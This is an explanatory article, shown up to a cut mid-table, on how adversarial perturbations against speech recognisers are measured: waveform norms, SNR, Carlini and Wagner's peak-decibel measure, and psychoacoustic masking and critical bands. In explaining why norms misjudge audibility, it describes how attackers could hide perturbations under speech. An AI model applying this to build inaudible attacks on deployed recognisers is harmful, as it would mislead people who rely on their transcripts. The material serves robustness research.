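# Measuring whether changes to speech audio can be heard: waveform norms, masking thresholds and the meaning of "imperceptible"

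## Background: recorded speech, adversarial perturbations and the need for a distance

Speech recognisers turn recordings into text, and a small adversarial perturbation can make them produce the wrong text. An adversarial perturbation is a signal added to a recording and chosen to make a machine-learning system give a wrong output. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* gives an example. Someone says "I'm taking a walk in Central Park", an attacker adds faint noise to the recording, and the recogniser writes "Call 911 immediately!", while a listener still hears the remark about a walk.

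Anyone can check the transcript by reading it, but it is harder to establish whether the listener noticed the noise. Attack studies have mostly computed a number for the size of the added signal, kept that number small, and assumed that people would not hear it. Explaining how well such numbers match what people hear requires some vocabulary from audio engineering.

### From air pressure to a list of numbers

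Sound reaches a microphone as rapid changes in air pressure. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) divides the conversion to digital form into two steps. Sampling measures the signal at regular instants, and quantisation rounds each measurement to an integer. Microphone speech usually has 16,000 samples a second at 16 bits each, so every sample is an integer between −32,768 and 32,767. A nine-second clip is then a list of 144,000 integers. Each cycle of a wave needs at least two samples, so this rate can capture frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Telephone speech stops at 4,000 Hz and needs only 8,000 samples a second.

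Some software divides the integers by 32,768 so that every sample lies between −1 and 1. A limit of 100 on the integer scale then becomes about 0.003, so a figure for the size of a perturbation means little unless the scale is given.

Engineers measure the strength of a sound by its root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude, which is the square root of the mean of the squared samples. Without the squaring, positive and negative samples would nearly cancel in the mean.

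### Decibels in a file and in a room

A decibel (dB) figure is a ratio on a logarithmic scale. For two amplitudes $A$ and $B$ it is $20\log_{10}(A/B)$. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so for two energies the coefficient is 10 instead of 20, and both formulas give the same value. A difference of 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude and a hundred in energy, and 6 dB is very nearly a factor of two in amplitude. Negative values mean that the first quantity is smaller.

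A decibel is a ratio, so it needs a reference, and digital audio and acoustics use different ones. In a file, the natural reference is the largest value the format can hold. Smith's *Mathematics of the Discrete Fourier Transform (DFT), with Audio Applications* calls this scale dBFS (decibels relative to full scale), where 0 dBFS is the maximum and typical levels are negative. In air, sound pressure level (dB SPL) uses a reference pressure of $2\times10^{-5}$ pascals, which Jurafsky and Martin give as the threshold of hearing. The copy of Smith's book on DSPRelated describes this reference as roughly the intensity of a 1,000 Hz tone that a person can barely hear.

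Only the playback equipment determines what level in dB SPL a given level in dBFS produces. A sound with an amplitude of 328 in a 16-bit file is at one hundredth of full scale, or −40 dBFS. If the listener's headphones play a full-scale signal at 90 dB SPL, this sound reaches the ear at 50 dB SPL. Turning the volume down by 30 dB lowers it to 20 dB SPL without changing the file. Differences in level are the same on both scales, and Indiana University's *An Acoustics Primer* notes that a drop of 6 dB is a halving on either one. The difference in level between the speech and a perturbation therefore stays the same at any volume setting, provided the equipment amplifies both equally. But the volume setting does change the perturbation's absolute level at the ear, and so its level relative to the threshold in quiet, which is the lowest level at which someone hears a tone of a given frequency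 when there is no other sound.

### The short-time spectrum

A list of samples gives the strength of a sound from moment to moment but hides its frequencies. Fourier analysis recovers them by treating any complex wave as a sum of sine waves, and the spectrum is the list of those waves with their strengths. One spectrum for a whole sentence would be of little use, because speech changes from one sound to the next within a fraction of a second. Engineers instead cut the signal into short overlapping windows, fade each window towards zero at its edges, and apply the discrete Fourier transform to each:

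$$X[k]=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x[n]\,e^{-j2\pi kn/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples in the window, and $X[k]$ is a complex number whose squared magnitude gives the energy near one frequency, $k$ times the sampling rate divided by $N$. The series of spectra is called the short-time spectrum. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, the vowel of "had" has peaks near 930, 1,860 and 3,020 Hz. Peaks like these distinguish one vowel from another.

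A longer window gives finer frequency detail but blurs timing. Recognisers often use 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds; OpenAI's Whisper does, according to a later chapter of Jurafsky and Martin (2026). At 16,000 samples a second, such a window holds 400 samples, shares 240 of them with the next window, and separates frequencies 40 Hz apart. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) uses windows of 2,048 samples that start every 512 samples. At the same sampling rate, each window would last 128 milliseconds and separate frequencies about 8 Hz apart.

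The transform is also linear, so the spectrum of speech plus a perturbation is the sum of their separate spectra. A researcher can therefore examine the perturbation on its own and compare it with the speech in each time window and at each frequency.

### Adding a perturbation and scoring the transcript

Let $x$ be the list of samples in the original recording and $\delta$ a second list of the same length. The altered recording is

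$$x'=x+\delta$$

with the addition done sample by sample. If $f$ is the recogniser, the attacker looks for a $\delta$ such that $f(x')$ differs from $f(x)$. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, set themselves a demanding version of this task. They chose a target sentence in advance and counted an attempt as a success only if Mozilla's DeepSpeech recogniser returned exactly that sentence, without a misspelling. Other researchers accept any transcript that is wrong enough. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for one perturbation that would spoil the transcript of almost any clip, and counted a success when the number of character edits between the old and new transcripts exceeded half the length of the original.

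The usual score for such damage is the word error rate (WER). One aligns the recogniser's output with a correct reference text, using as few edits as possible, and computes

$$\text{WER}=100\times\frac{\text{substitutions}+\text{deletions}+\text{insertions}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a thirteen-word telephone utterance in which the recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, for a WER of 76.9%. In the Central Park example, the reference has seven words and the false transcript has three. Turning the reference into the transcript takes at least three substitutions and four deletions, so the WER is 100%. The WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. If the two sentences were swapped, there would be seven errors against three reference words, for a WER of 233%.

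A high WER doesn't always mean that an attack is useful. Carlini and Wagner remark that changing "test sentence" to "test sentense" does little for an adversary, though the WER is 50%. WER also doesn't measure what a listener hears, since a loud burst of static and an inaudible perturbation may produce the same wrong transcript and so the same score. Audibility needs a separate measure that depends on $\delta$, and perhaps on $x$, but not on the transcript.

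### Three measures of size

The simplest candidate distances are waveform norms, each a single number computed only from the perturbation's sample values. For example, suppose a recording has three samples, $x=(100,-200,200)$, and the perturbation is $\delta=(2,1,-2)$. The perturbed recording is then $x'=x+\delta=(102,-199,198)$.

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared samples:

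$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}=\sqrt{4+1+4}=3$$

It depends only on the total energy of the perturbation. The L-infinity norm, or max-norm, is the largest absolute sample value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|=2$$

The perturbation $(0,3,0)$ has the same energy and therefore the same L2 norm of 3, but its L-infinity norm is 3 instead of 2 because all of its energy is in one sample.

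The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) brings in the original recording. It is the energy of the original divided by the energy of the perturbation, in decibels:

$$\text{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}=20\log_{10}\frac{300}{3}=40\text{ dB}$$

Doubling every sample of $\delta$ would lower the SNR to about 34 dB, so a higher SNR means a weaker perturbation. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) gives the same formula and interpretation.

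An SNR limit is an L2 limit in another form. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) spells out the conversion: to keep the SNR at or above $s$ decibels, require

$$\|\delta\|_2\le\|x\|_2\,10^{-s/20}$$

For the toy recording, an SNR limit of 40 dB allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of 3, and a limit of 20 dB allows 30. The permitted norm grows with the recording's energy, so a loud clip allows a stronger perturbation than a quiet one. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) calculates SNR from RMS amplitudes and multiplies the whole perturbation by one factor to reach the target. This gives the same result as using L2 norms, because RMS is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of samples, and that divisor cancels when the recording and perturbation cover the same stretch of audio.

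Speech papers also use a decibel figure that looks like an SNR and is not one. Carlini and Wagner compare peaks instead of energies:

$$dB_x(\delta)=20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}$$

Their printed definition omits the absolute-value bars, which the logarithm needs because samples are often negative. This measure is the L-infinity norm of the perturbation relative to that of the speech, and it is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the speech. In the toy example, $(2,1,-2)$ scores −40 dB and $(0,3,0)$ scores about −36.5 dB, although both have an SNR of 40 dB. Anyone comparing "30 dB" across papers has to check which ratio each paper uses.

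Neekhara and colleagues report both the raw L-infinity limit and the perturbation's level relative to the peak of the speech. On their test recordings, a limit of 100 corresponded to an average of −41.86 dB, a limit of 200 to −35.84 dB and a limit of 400 to −29.82 dB, about 6 dB for each doubling. The speech in those clips must therefore have peaked at around 12,400 on the 16-bit scale. The limit of 100 is about 50 dB below full scale, and its sound pressure level depends on the listener's volume setting.

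### Why a robustness claim needs a distance

Suppose a company advertises its recogniser as robust. It cannot mean that no addition to a recording will ever change the transcript. If $z$ is a recording of some other sentence, the perturbation $\delta=z-x$ turns $x$ into $z$, and the transcript then ought to change. A sensible claim has to restrict the perturbations it covers, and it usually takes this form: for a given recording $x$ and every $\delta$ whose size is smaller than $\varepsilon$,

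$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)$$

What a user can learn from this statement depends on how "size" relates to hearing. If $\varepsilon$ marks the point where people begin to notice a change, the user learns that anyone who wants to force a different transcript must add a sound that somebody present could detect. If $\varepsilon$ does not match what people hear, the statement may still be true of the samples, but the user cannot tell which real attacks it rules out. Some inaudible perturbations might exceed the limit, where the claim does not apply. The limit might also include plainly audible perturbations, in which case a failure within it is not evidence of an inaudible attack.

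Attackers' claims depend on the distance in the same way. Qin and colleagues require that people be unable to tell $x'$ from $x$ by ear, but a panel of listeners could not check this at every step of a search. Carlini and Wagner allowed their program up to 5,000 rounds of adjustment per attempt, and a guarantee over every $\delta$ below $\varepsilon$ covers far more candidates. The computation therefore has to use a formula in place of listeners, even when listeners judge the finished clips.

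The formulas that speech researchers first used for this came from work on images. According to Carlini and Wagner, most image researchers had settled on the family of norms that includes L2 and L-infinity, and most often used L-infinity, the largest change to any pixel. These norms suited images because, according to Qin and colleagues, minimising one yields a picture that looks the same as the original, and researchers could even fool a classifier with changes too small to alter the image's 8-bit brightness values.

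Carlini and Wagner kept the convention when they built the first perturbations that could make a neural speech recogniser output any chosen sentence. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) traces their method, which capped the perturbation's decibel level at any moment, to their earlier attack on image classifiers. They lowered the cap step by step until the program could find no further solution. The average result was −31 dB, meaning that the perturbation's largest sample was about one thirty-fifth of the speech's largest sample. They compared this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval ran from −15 dB to −45 dB, or from roughly a sixth of the speech's peak to less than a hundredth. They acknowledged that the measure might be imperfect but said that a small enough perturbation would still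 be imperceptible, and they invited readers to listen to the clips.

Neekhara and colleagues adopted the same convention the following year, while Qin and colleagues used masking, the effect by which one sound makes another inaudible. Researchers still use energy limits. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of attacks on fine-tuned speech recognisers, holds its perturbations to an SNR of 27 dB, which means they have about one five-hundredth of the energy of the speech.

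## What a waveform norm measures and what it leaves out

An SNR limit such as the 27 dB in *TransferBreaker* caps how much energy an attacker may add to a recording. The attacker still chooses when and at what frequencies to add it, and both strongly affect what a listener hears. Waveform norms in general have similar gaps, and simple calculations show how large they are.

### Energy and its place in the spectrum

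The L2 norm is a sum over samples, but Parseval's theorem gives the same quantity as a sum over frequencies. If $\Delta[k]$ is the discrete Fourier transform of a perturbation $\delta$ with $N$ samples, then

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}|\delta[n]|^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}|\Delta[k]|^2$$

The left side is the squared L2 norm. The right side adds up the energy at every frequency with equal weight. The two sides are equal because the transform, apart from a scale factor, is a rotation in $N$ dimensions, which does not change the length of a vector.

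For example, the four-sample perturbation $(3,0,0,0)$ is a click whose four spectral values all equal 3, so the right side is $36/4=9$. The perturbation $(1.5,-1.5,1.5,-1.5)$ has a single non-zero spectral value of 6, so the right side is again $36/4=9$. Both have an L2 norm of 3, although the first contains every frequency equally and the second contains only one. Moving a perturbation to a different time in the clip doesn't change its L2 norm or the SNR either.

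The L-infinity norms of these two signals do differ, at 3 and 1.5. In general

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{N}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

so the two norms can disagree by a factor of up to $\sqrt N$. For one second of audio at 16,000 samples a second that factor is about 126, or 42 dB. For ten seconds it is 52 dB.

### Equal norms, different sounds

Two perturbations show the extremes of that range. One is a click, with a single sample of $\varepsilon$ and 15,999 zeros. The other alternates between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ for the whole second. Both have an L-infinity norm of $\varepsilon$, but their energies are $\varepsilon^2$ and $16{,}000\,\varepsilon^2$, a difference of 42 dB. The alternating signal is a steady tone at 8,000 Hz, the highest frequency the file can hold, and playback equipment may weaken it. If the sign changes every two samples instead, the result is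 a tone at 4,000 Hz with the same L-infinity norm and energy, at a frequency where hearing is acute.

The L2 norm at least distinguishes a click from a tone, and some evidence supports using energy for short sounds. According to the handbook chapter *Psychoacoustics*, the level a listener needs to detect a tone shorter than about 200 milliseconds rises by about 3 dB each time the duration halves, so the energy at threshold stays roughly constant. Beyond about 500 milliseconds, the level at threshold hardly depends on duration. A ten-second tone has ten times the energy of a one-second tone at the same level, but is about equally easy to detect. If only about 200 milliseconds of the tone count, the energy gap between the click and the steady tone shrinks from 42 dB to about 35 dB. This figure is rough because the measurements used tones, and a click spreads its energy over the whole spectrum.

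Frequency makes a comparable difference. Audio engineers often approximate the threshold in quiet with a formula that they credit to a 1979 paper by E. Terhardt, "Calculating Virtual Pitch". Beauchamp (2014), in *Terhardt article*, a message to a mailing list on hearing, quoted it from a textbook by Bosi and Goldberg and asked whether anyone had checked it. Qin and colleagues use the same formula. With $f$ in kilohertz and the result in dB SPL, it is

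$$T(f)=3.64\,f^{-0.8}-6.5\,e^{-0.6(f-3.3)^2}+10^{-3}f^4$$

The first term raises the threshold at low frequencies, the second lowers it around 3.3 kHz, and the third raises it at high frequencies. The calculation for four tones follows.

| Frequency | First term | Second term | Third term | Threshold (dB SPL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 22.97 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 23.0 |
| 1,000 Hz | 3.64 | −0.27 | 0.00 | 3.4 |
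| 3,300 Hz | 1.40 | −6.50 | 0.12 | −5.0 |
| 8,000 Hz | 0.69 | 0.00 | 4.10 | 4.8 |

To be heard, a tone at 100 Hz needs to be 28 dB higher in level than a tone at 3,300 Hz, which is about 620 times the energy. Suppose each tone lasts one second and has an amplitude of 10 on the 16-bit scale, and the headphones play a full-scale signal at 90 dB SPL. The two tones have identical L2 and L-infinity norms, and both reach the ear at about 20 dB SPL. In silence, the low tone is 3 dB below the hearing threshold at its frequency, while the high tone is 25 dB above the threshold at its frequency.

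The formula represents a young listener with acute hearing, according to both Painter and Spanias (2000), in *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*, and the textbook section *Absolute Threshold of Hearing*. Its curve is also smoother than the measured thresholds in *Psychoacoustics*, for two-eared listening in an open sound field, which have the same dip at 3 to 4 kHz but also a peak around 8 to 9 kHz, where the formula keeps rising. Listeners with normal hearing may differ from the average by as much as 20 dB at a given frequency. The gap for a particular person could therefore be well under or well over 28 dB, but an unweighted norm sets it to zero for everyone.

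Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Beyond L_p clipping* that an attacker can change low frequencies more than high ones without being heard. Their example is poor because it compares 100–200 Hz with 10,000–20,000 Hz, and Terhardt's formula puts the threshold in quiet at 15,000 Hz at about 51 dB SPL, far above its value at 100 Hz. Considering only the threshold in quiet, their conclusion is reasonable for speech at 16,000 samples a second, which has nothing above 8,000 Hz.

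Whether a perturbation can be heard also depends on what other sound is present at that moment, which a norm does not measure. Take a one-second clip whose first half is a vowel with an RMS amplitude of 3,000 and whose second half is a pause with background noise at an RMS amplitude of 10. Add a tenth of a second of hiss with an RMS amplitude of 30. Wherever the hiss falls, its norms are the same and the SNR of the clip is 47 dB. During the vowel, the speech is 40 dB stronger than the hiss. In the pause, the hiss is 9.5 dB stronger than the background and, on the same headphones, reaches the ear at roughly 30 dB SPL, where it is easy to hear. Attacks that limit the L-infinity norm are prone to this problem because, as Qin and colleagues point out, the limit tends to produce a small perturbation spread consistently through the clip, so the pauses contain as much of it as the vowels.

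JJ Johnston and Karlheinz Brandenburg made a well-known set of sound clips to show how masking helps audio compression, and Slaney (2025) reposted them in *13dB Miracle*. *The Simulated 13dB Miracle* describes two noisy versions of the same music, both with an SNR of 13.6 dB, so the noise had about one twenty-third of the music's energy. In one version, the noise had a flat spectrum and a constant level, and the music sounded grossly distorted. In the other, the noise followed the music so that the music masked it, and it was almost inaudible. Because this was a demonstration with music and not a controlled experiment with speech, it gives little information about exactly where the limit of audibility lies. It is still evidence against treating SNR as a measure of how noisy a recording sounds.

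### Large norms, nearly the same sound

Norms also go wrong in the other direction. Reverse the polarity of a recording, so that every positive sample becomes negative and the reverse. The altered recording is $x'=-x$, which makes the perturbation $\delta=-2x$. Its L2 norm is twice that of the speech, so

$$\text{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{2\|x\|_2}\approx-6\text{ dB}$$

The perturbation has four times the energy of the speech, and its largest sample is twice the largest sample of the speech. By any norm this is an enormous change. Yet every magnitude in the short-time spectrum is exactly what it was, and a listener who gets the reversed signal in both ears will notice little or nothing. (Reversing it in one ear only is another matter.)

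A short delay has a similar effect. At 16,000 samples a second, one sample lasts 62.5 microseconds, a quarter of the period of a 4,000 Hz tone. Delaying that tone by one sample shifts it by 90 degrees, and the difference between the two versions is itself a 4,000 Hz tone with $\sqrt2$ times the amplitude. The SNR is −3 dB. Sound travels about two centimetres in that time, so a listener who leans back slightly from a loudspeaker imposes the same delay. For a tone of frequency $f$ and a sampling rate $f_s$, the general result is

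$$\text{SNR}=-20\log_{10}\!\left(2\sin\frac{\pi f}{f_s}\right)$$

This gives about 28 dB at 100 Hz, 8 dB at 1,000 Hz and −3 dB at 4,000 Hz, so the same inaudible delay looks like a minor disturbance to a low tone and a severe one to a high tone.

Changes in volume also count toward the limit. Multiplying a recording by 0.955 lowers its level by 0.4 dB, which hardly anyone would notice without a direct comparison. The difference between the two versions, treated as noise, gives an SNR of 27 dB, which is the limit *TransferBreaker* sets for an attack. An attacker could put the same energy into a whistle in a silent passage, which would be easy to hear.

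Everyday audio compression, too, relies on large differences that people don't hear. The patent *Perceptual coding of audio signals* describes a coder that chooses how coarsely to round each component so that the rounding noise stays below a noise threshold, though perhaps only just below it. According to the patent, conventional signal-to-noise ratios for such recordings may be relatively low. A limit on the norm tight enough to exclude audible hiss could therefore also exclude an ordinary compressed copy of the same recording.

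### The peak-decibel measure of Carlini and Wagner

The decibel measure of Carlini and Wagner compares the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the original. Their results varied a good deal with the task:

| Task | Distortion | Perturbation's peak relative to the original's |
|---|---|---|
| Make speech transcribe as a chosen sentence | −31 dB on average | 1/35 |
| The same, with a better loss function but for a simpler decoder only | −38 dB on average | 1/79 |
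| Produce 50 characters of text per second of audio | −18 dB on average | 1/8 |
| Make classical music transcribe as a chosen sentence | −20 dB on average | 1/10 |
| Make speech transcribe as silence | below −45 dB | less than 1/178 |

They also found that each extra character in the target sentence raised the perturbation's level by about 0.1 dB. Making a perturbation survive added random noise raised its level by about 10 dB, and making it survive MP3 compression raised it by about 15 dB.

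These figures are useful for comparing how hard the tasks are for the attacker. As measures of audibility, they have most of the faults of the L-infinity norm, because they depend on the perturbation only through that norm. The click and the steady tone score the same, as do the tones at 100 and 3,300 Hz, and the hiss scores the same in the pause as under the vowel. Reversed polarity scores +6 dB. The one-sample delay of a 4,000 Hz tone scores from 0 to +6 dB, depending on where in the cycle the samples fall.

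Dividing by the peak of the original improves on the raw norm by making the measure independent of the recording's overall volume, but it also lets a single loud sound distort the score. If the speech in a clip peaks at 3,000 and the speaker coughs once with a peak of 12,000, the cough lowers the score for the entire clip by 12 dB, though it does nothing to hide the perturbation in the sentences before and after it.

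Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB to the background noise of a quiet room, but people do hear that noise once the talking stops. Descriptions of room noise also normally give an average level, whereas this measure compares two single samples. They also plot a randomly chosen original waveform and its altered version at −30 dB, and the two lines are nearly impossible to tell apart. The plot covers 500 samples, or about 31 milliseconds, and the perturbation is at most one thirtieth of the height of the speech. Any perturbation of that size would be nearly invisible in such a plot, whether it was a low rumble or a piercing whistle. When Qin and colleagues later asked listeners about clips made with this method, most reported hearing noise.

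### Why researchers keep using norms

Norms are still useful because anyone with the original and altered files can compute one and get the same answer, without knowing the volume setting, choosing a model of hearing or recruiting listeners. A reader can therefore check a reported norm exactly, which is much harder with a claim about how something sounded.

Norms are also convenient for optimisation. An attack usually works by repeatedly changing the recording a little in whatever direction most increases the recogniser's error, then pulling the result back inside the permitted limit. Both steps are easy with a norm. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) explains that the best direction is the gradient of the error for an L2 limit and the sign of the gradient for an L-infinity limit. To bring the result back inside the limit, the program caps the change to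 each sample for L-infinity and scales the whole perturbation down for L2. With the learned image distance that Laidlaw and colleagues prefer, both steps need approximate numerical methods because a neural network defines the distance.

Abdullah and colleagues argue that clipping a waveform distorts it and adds harmonics that listeners find unpleasant, so norm-clipped attacks will always sound worse than attacks that take hearing into account. They are right about the distortion and the harmonics, but these attacks clip the perturbation and not the speech, and the harmonics are only as loud as the perturbation allows. "Always" is too strong, since a clipped perturbation can be too faint to hear. Qin and colleagues also found a norm useful, because it was difficult to hold their perturbation under a masking threshold directly when nothing restricted its magnitude. They began with an L-infinity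 limit of 2,000, reduced it step by step, and turned to masking only once they had a fairly small perturbation that worked.

A further reason is that norms permit proofs. Suppose that a recogniser gives the right transcript a score that exceeds the best rival's by a margin $m$, and that a perturbation can change this margin by at most $K\|\delta\|$. Then no perturbation with

$$\|\delta\|<\frac{m}{K}$$

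can change the transcript. For a margin that is a weighted sum of the samples, $K$ is the L2 norm of the weights if the limit is on L2, and the sum of their absolute values if the limit is on L-infinity. Bounding $K$ for a deep network is much harder, but at least the set of permitted perturbations has a simple shape.

Some recent work supplements a norm limit with other measures. *SafeSpeech* (2025) alters voice recordings so that speech synthesisers cannot learn to imitate the speaker. It notes that a limit on sample values cannot completely represent human perception, so it also optimises an intelligibility score and an L2 distance between short-time spectra. The L2 distance may add less than expected, because if it includes the phase of each component, Parseval's theorem makes it nearly the same as the L2 norm of the waveform. A distance between magnitudes alone would at least be zero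 when the only change is reversed polarity.

### The same dispute over images

Image researchers, from whom the speech field borrowed its norms, also question them. Laidlaw and colleagues note that L2 distance is a poor match for human vision when an image is blurred or shifted slightly, much as it is a poor match for hearing when a sound is delayed. Their main objection is that norms are too narrow. They think people cannot see almost all of the changes made by the usual norm-limited attacks on images, but that these attacks cover only part of the set of changes people cannot see. When they tested image classifiers against five kinds of attack at once, a classifier trained to resist L-infinity attacks was right 0.5% of the time, one trained on L2 attacks 12.3%, and one trained with a learned perceptual distance 32.5%.

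*RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, avoids calling its perturbations imperceptible. According to the paper, an L-infinity bound alone does not show how much an image is distorted. On a structural similarity index where 1 means identical, its images averaged 0.85 at the smallest perturbation limit and 0.47 at the largest. Replacing the norm with a single better measure may not solve the problem. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality measures together, arguing that such measures give conflicting results for adversarial images and that an attacker can optimise against them.

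### How small is small enough?

The best argument for norms in speech comes from Carlini and Wagner, who argued that a small enough perturbation will be imperceptible whatever the measure's faults. This is true at a fixed playback level, and Parseval's theorem helps show why. The energy at any one frequency cannot exceed the total energy. If the total is too weak to hear even when concentrated at the ear's most sensitive frequency, it is too weak to hear however the attacker distributes it.

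An L-infinity limit low enough to give this guarantee permits no change at all. By Terhardt's formula, the lowest hearing threshold is about −5 dB SPL. If the headphones play a full-scale signal at 90 dB SPL, that threshold is 95 dB below full scale, or an amplitude of about 0.6 on the 16-bit scale. Samples are integers, so the smallest non-zero L-infinity norm is 1, which exceeds the limit. An L2 limit leaves slightly more room. If the ear adds up energy over about 200 milliseconds, the attacker could alter roughly 540 samples in the whole clip by one unit each.

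Designers of audio coders also don't know how loud people will play a recording. Painter and Spanias explain that designers often match the lowest point of the threshold curve to the energy of one bit of signal amplitude, which amounts to assuming that the smallest sound the file can hold will play at about 0 dB SPL. Under this convention, too, anything much larger than a single amplitude step might be audible in silence. If the listener turns the volume up by 20 dB, the permitted amplitude falls by a factor of ten.

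Published attacks make much larger changes than this. In a clip that peaks at 10,000, a distortion of −31 dB has a largest sample of about 280. Reducing that to 0.6 would require a distortion of about −85 dB, with an amplitude nearly 500 times smaller. Proving that a recogniser is robust up to that limit would be of almost no use, because attackers can make far larger changes that nobody notices. In the 13.6 dB demonstration, the shaped noise had one twenty-third of the energy of the music and was almost inaudible.

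The limit is so low because a single number has to keep changes inaudible even in the worst case, which is a pure tone at the ear's most sensitive frequency in complete silence. Speech is rarely silent for long, and it masks much of any sound added to it. A higher limit could take advantage of this masking during a loud vowel, but it would also apply in the next pause, where the same noise is easy to hear.

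## What hearing experiments show about audibility and masking

If the limit on added sound rises during loud vowels and falls during pauses, it must be based on measurements of how much sound the speech hides, an effect called masking. Researchers have studied masking since at least the 1930s, mostly with tones and bands of noise, because they can specify these exactly and vary one property at a time.

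### A threshold is a point on a curve

*Psychoacoustics* explains that the probability of a listener detecting a faint sound rises gradually with the sound's level. Experimenters therefore pick a detection rate and call the corresponding level the threshold. In a two-alternative forced-choice test, for example, the listener hears two intervals and must pick the one that contains the tone. Guessing gives 50% correct, and experimenters often set the threshold at the level that gives 75%.

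A simple model helps to interpret the 75%. Suppose the listener hears the tone on a share $p$ of the trials and guesses on the others. The share of correct answers is then

$$P(\text{correct})=p+\tfrac12(1-p)$$

which is 75% when $p$ is one half. On this model, a listener hears a sound exactly at threshold about half the time. A fainter sound that the listener hears on 10% of trials gives 55% correct, and it would take several hundred trials to distinguish that from guessing. But if a long clip offers ten independent chances to hear the sound, the listener will notice it at least once about 65% of the time. Real detection is less all-or-nothing than this, but the calculation shows why "below threshold" does not mean "never heard".

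### The threshold in quiet

The threshold in quiet, which Terhardt's formula approximates, depends partly on where one measures the sound. One method places a microphone near the eardrum. Another uses a loudspeaker in a room without echoes and measures the level where the centre of the listener's head had been.

The threshold curve measured at the eardrum differs in shape from the one measured with a loudspeaker. According to *Psychoacoustics*, the inner ear is about equally sensitive to all frequencies, except perhaps very low and very high ones, and the eardrum curve has only minor peaks and dips, of about 5 dB, between 200 and 13,000 Hz. The loudspeaker curve dips at 3,000 to 4,000 Hz because the outer ear and ear canal resonate and boost sounds in that region, by about 15 dB at 3,000 Hz. Headphones deliver sound to the ear differently from a distant loudspeaker, so the depth of the dip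 may depend on the equipment. Using both ears instead of one lowers the threshold by about 2 dB.

These curves describe pure tones. Painter and Spanias warn designers of audio coders against treating the curve as a direct limit on coding noise, which usually contains many frequencies at once. The same warning applies to most adversarial perturbations.

### Critical bands

People rarely hear speech in silence, so measurements made with a second sound present are more important. In 1940 Harvey Fletcher, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, published a summary of his work on masking. Its best-known part is the experiment that Patterson (1995) calls "band-widening" in *The auditory filterbank*.

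The experimenter plays a tone with a narrow band of noise centred on it and finds the threshold, the level at which a listener can just detect the tone. The experimenter then widens the band, keeping the noise energy per hertz the same, and measures the threshold again. At first, widening the band raises the threshold. Past a certain width, further widening has almost no effect, even though the total noise energy keeps growing.

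Take a tone at 1,000 Hz and suppose that this critical width is 160 Hz. Widening the noise from 40 to 80 Hz doubles its energy and raises the tone's threshold by 3 dB. Widening it from 80 to 160 Hz raises the threshold by another 3 dB. Going from 160 to 320 Hz doubles the energy once more, but the threshold stays where it was. (Measured curves bend more gently than this.)

Fletcher proposed that the ear works like a bank of overlapping filters, each of which passes a limited range of frequencies. Different places along the basilar membrane, a strip of tissue in the inner ear, respond best to different frequencies. To detect a tone in noise, the listener relies on a filter centred near the tone, and noise outside that filter does not mask it. This idea led to the power spectrum model, in which the threshold of a tone depends on how much of the masker's energy passes through the filter centred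 on it, as Carlyon (1995) summarises in *Fletcher and the power spectrum model of hearing*. The model is usually also taken to assume that the tone becomes detectable at a fixed ratio of tone to noise at the filter's output.

The SNR of a whole clip therefore compares the wrong quantities for adversarial audio. A strong vowel component at 500 Hz adds a lot of energy to the speech but does little to hide noise at 5,000 Hz, so the perturbation has to be compared with the speech in roughly the same band.

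Eberhard Zwicker arrived at similar bandwidths, mainly from judgements of loudness, according to Acoustics Today's *History of Psychoacoustics* (2015). Painter and Spanias describe an experiment of this kind, in which the experimenter widens a band of noise while keeping its total level the same. The loudness stays constant until the band exceeds the critical width, then grows as the energy spreads into neighbouring filters. Masking and loudness experiments give similar widths, which is a good reason to think that both reflect the same filtering in the ear.

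Zwicker's critical bands are about 100 Hz wide up to 500 Hz and about 20% of the centre frequency above that. The usual approximation, with $f$ in hertz, is

$$\text{BW}(f)=25+75\left[1+1.4\left(\frac{f}{1000}\right)^2\right]^{0.69}$$

The Bark scale measures frequency in these units, so that one Bark is the width of one critical band:

$$z(f)=13\arctan(0.00076f)+3.5\arctan\left[\left(\frac{f}{7500}\right)^2\right]$$

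Later researchers measured the filters by putting the tone in the middle of a gap, or notch, between two bands of noise and tracking how quickly the tone's threshold fell as they widened the gap. Having noise on both sides prevents listeners from relying on a filter slightly to one side of the tone, where there is less noise, as they can when all the noise is on the other side. Because the threshold follows the amount of noise that gets through, the rate at which it falls gives the shape of the filter, which has a rounded top and steep sides. The filter's width is often given as the equivalent rectangular bandwidth (ERB), the width of a flat-topped filter with the same peak that would pass the same power of white noise. *Psychoacoustics* gives the ERB in hertz as $24.7\,(0.00437f+1)$, where $f$ is the filter's centre frequency in hertz.

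| Frequency (Hz) | Position (Bark) | Critical bandwidth (Hz) | ERB (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 101 | 35 |
| 500 | 4.7 | 117 | 79 |
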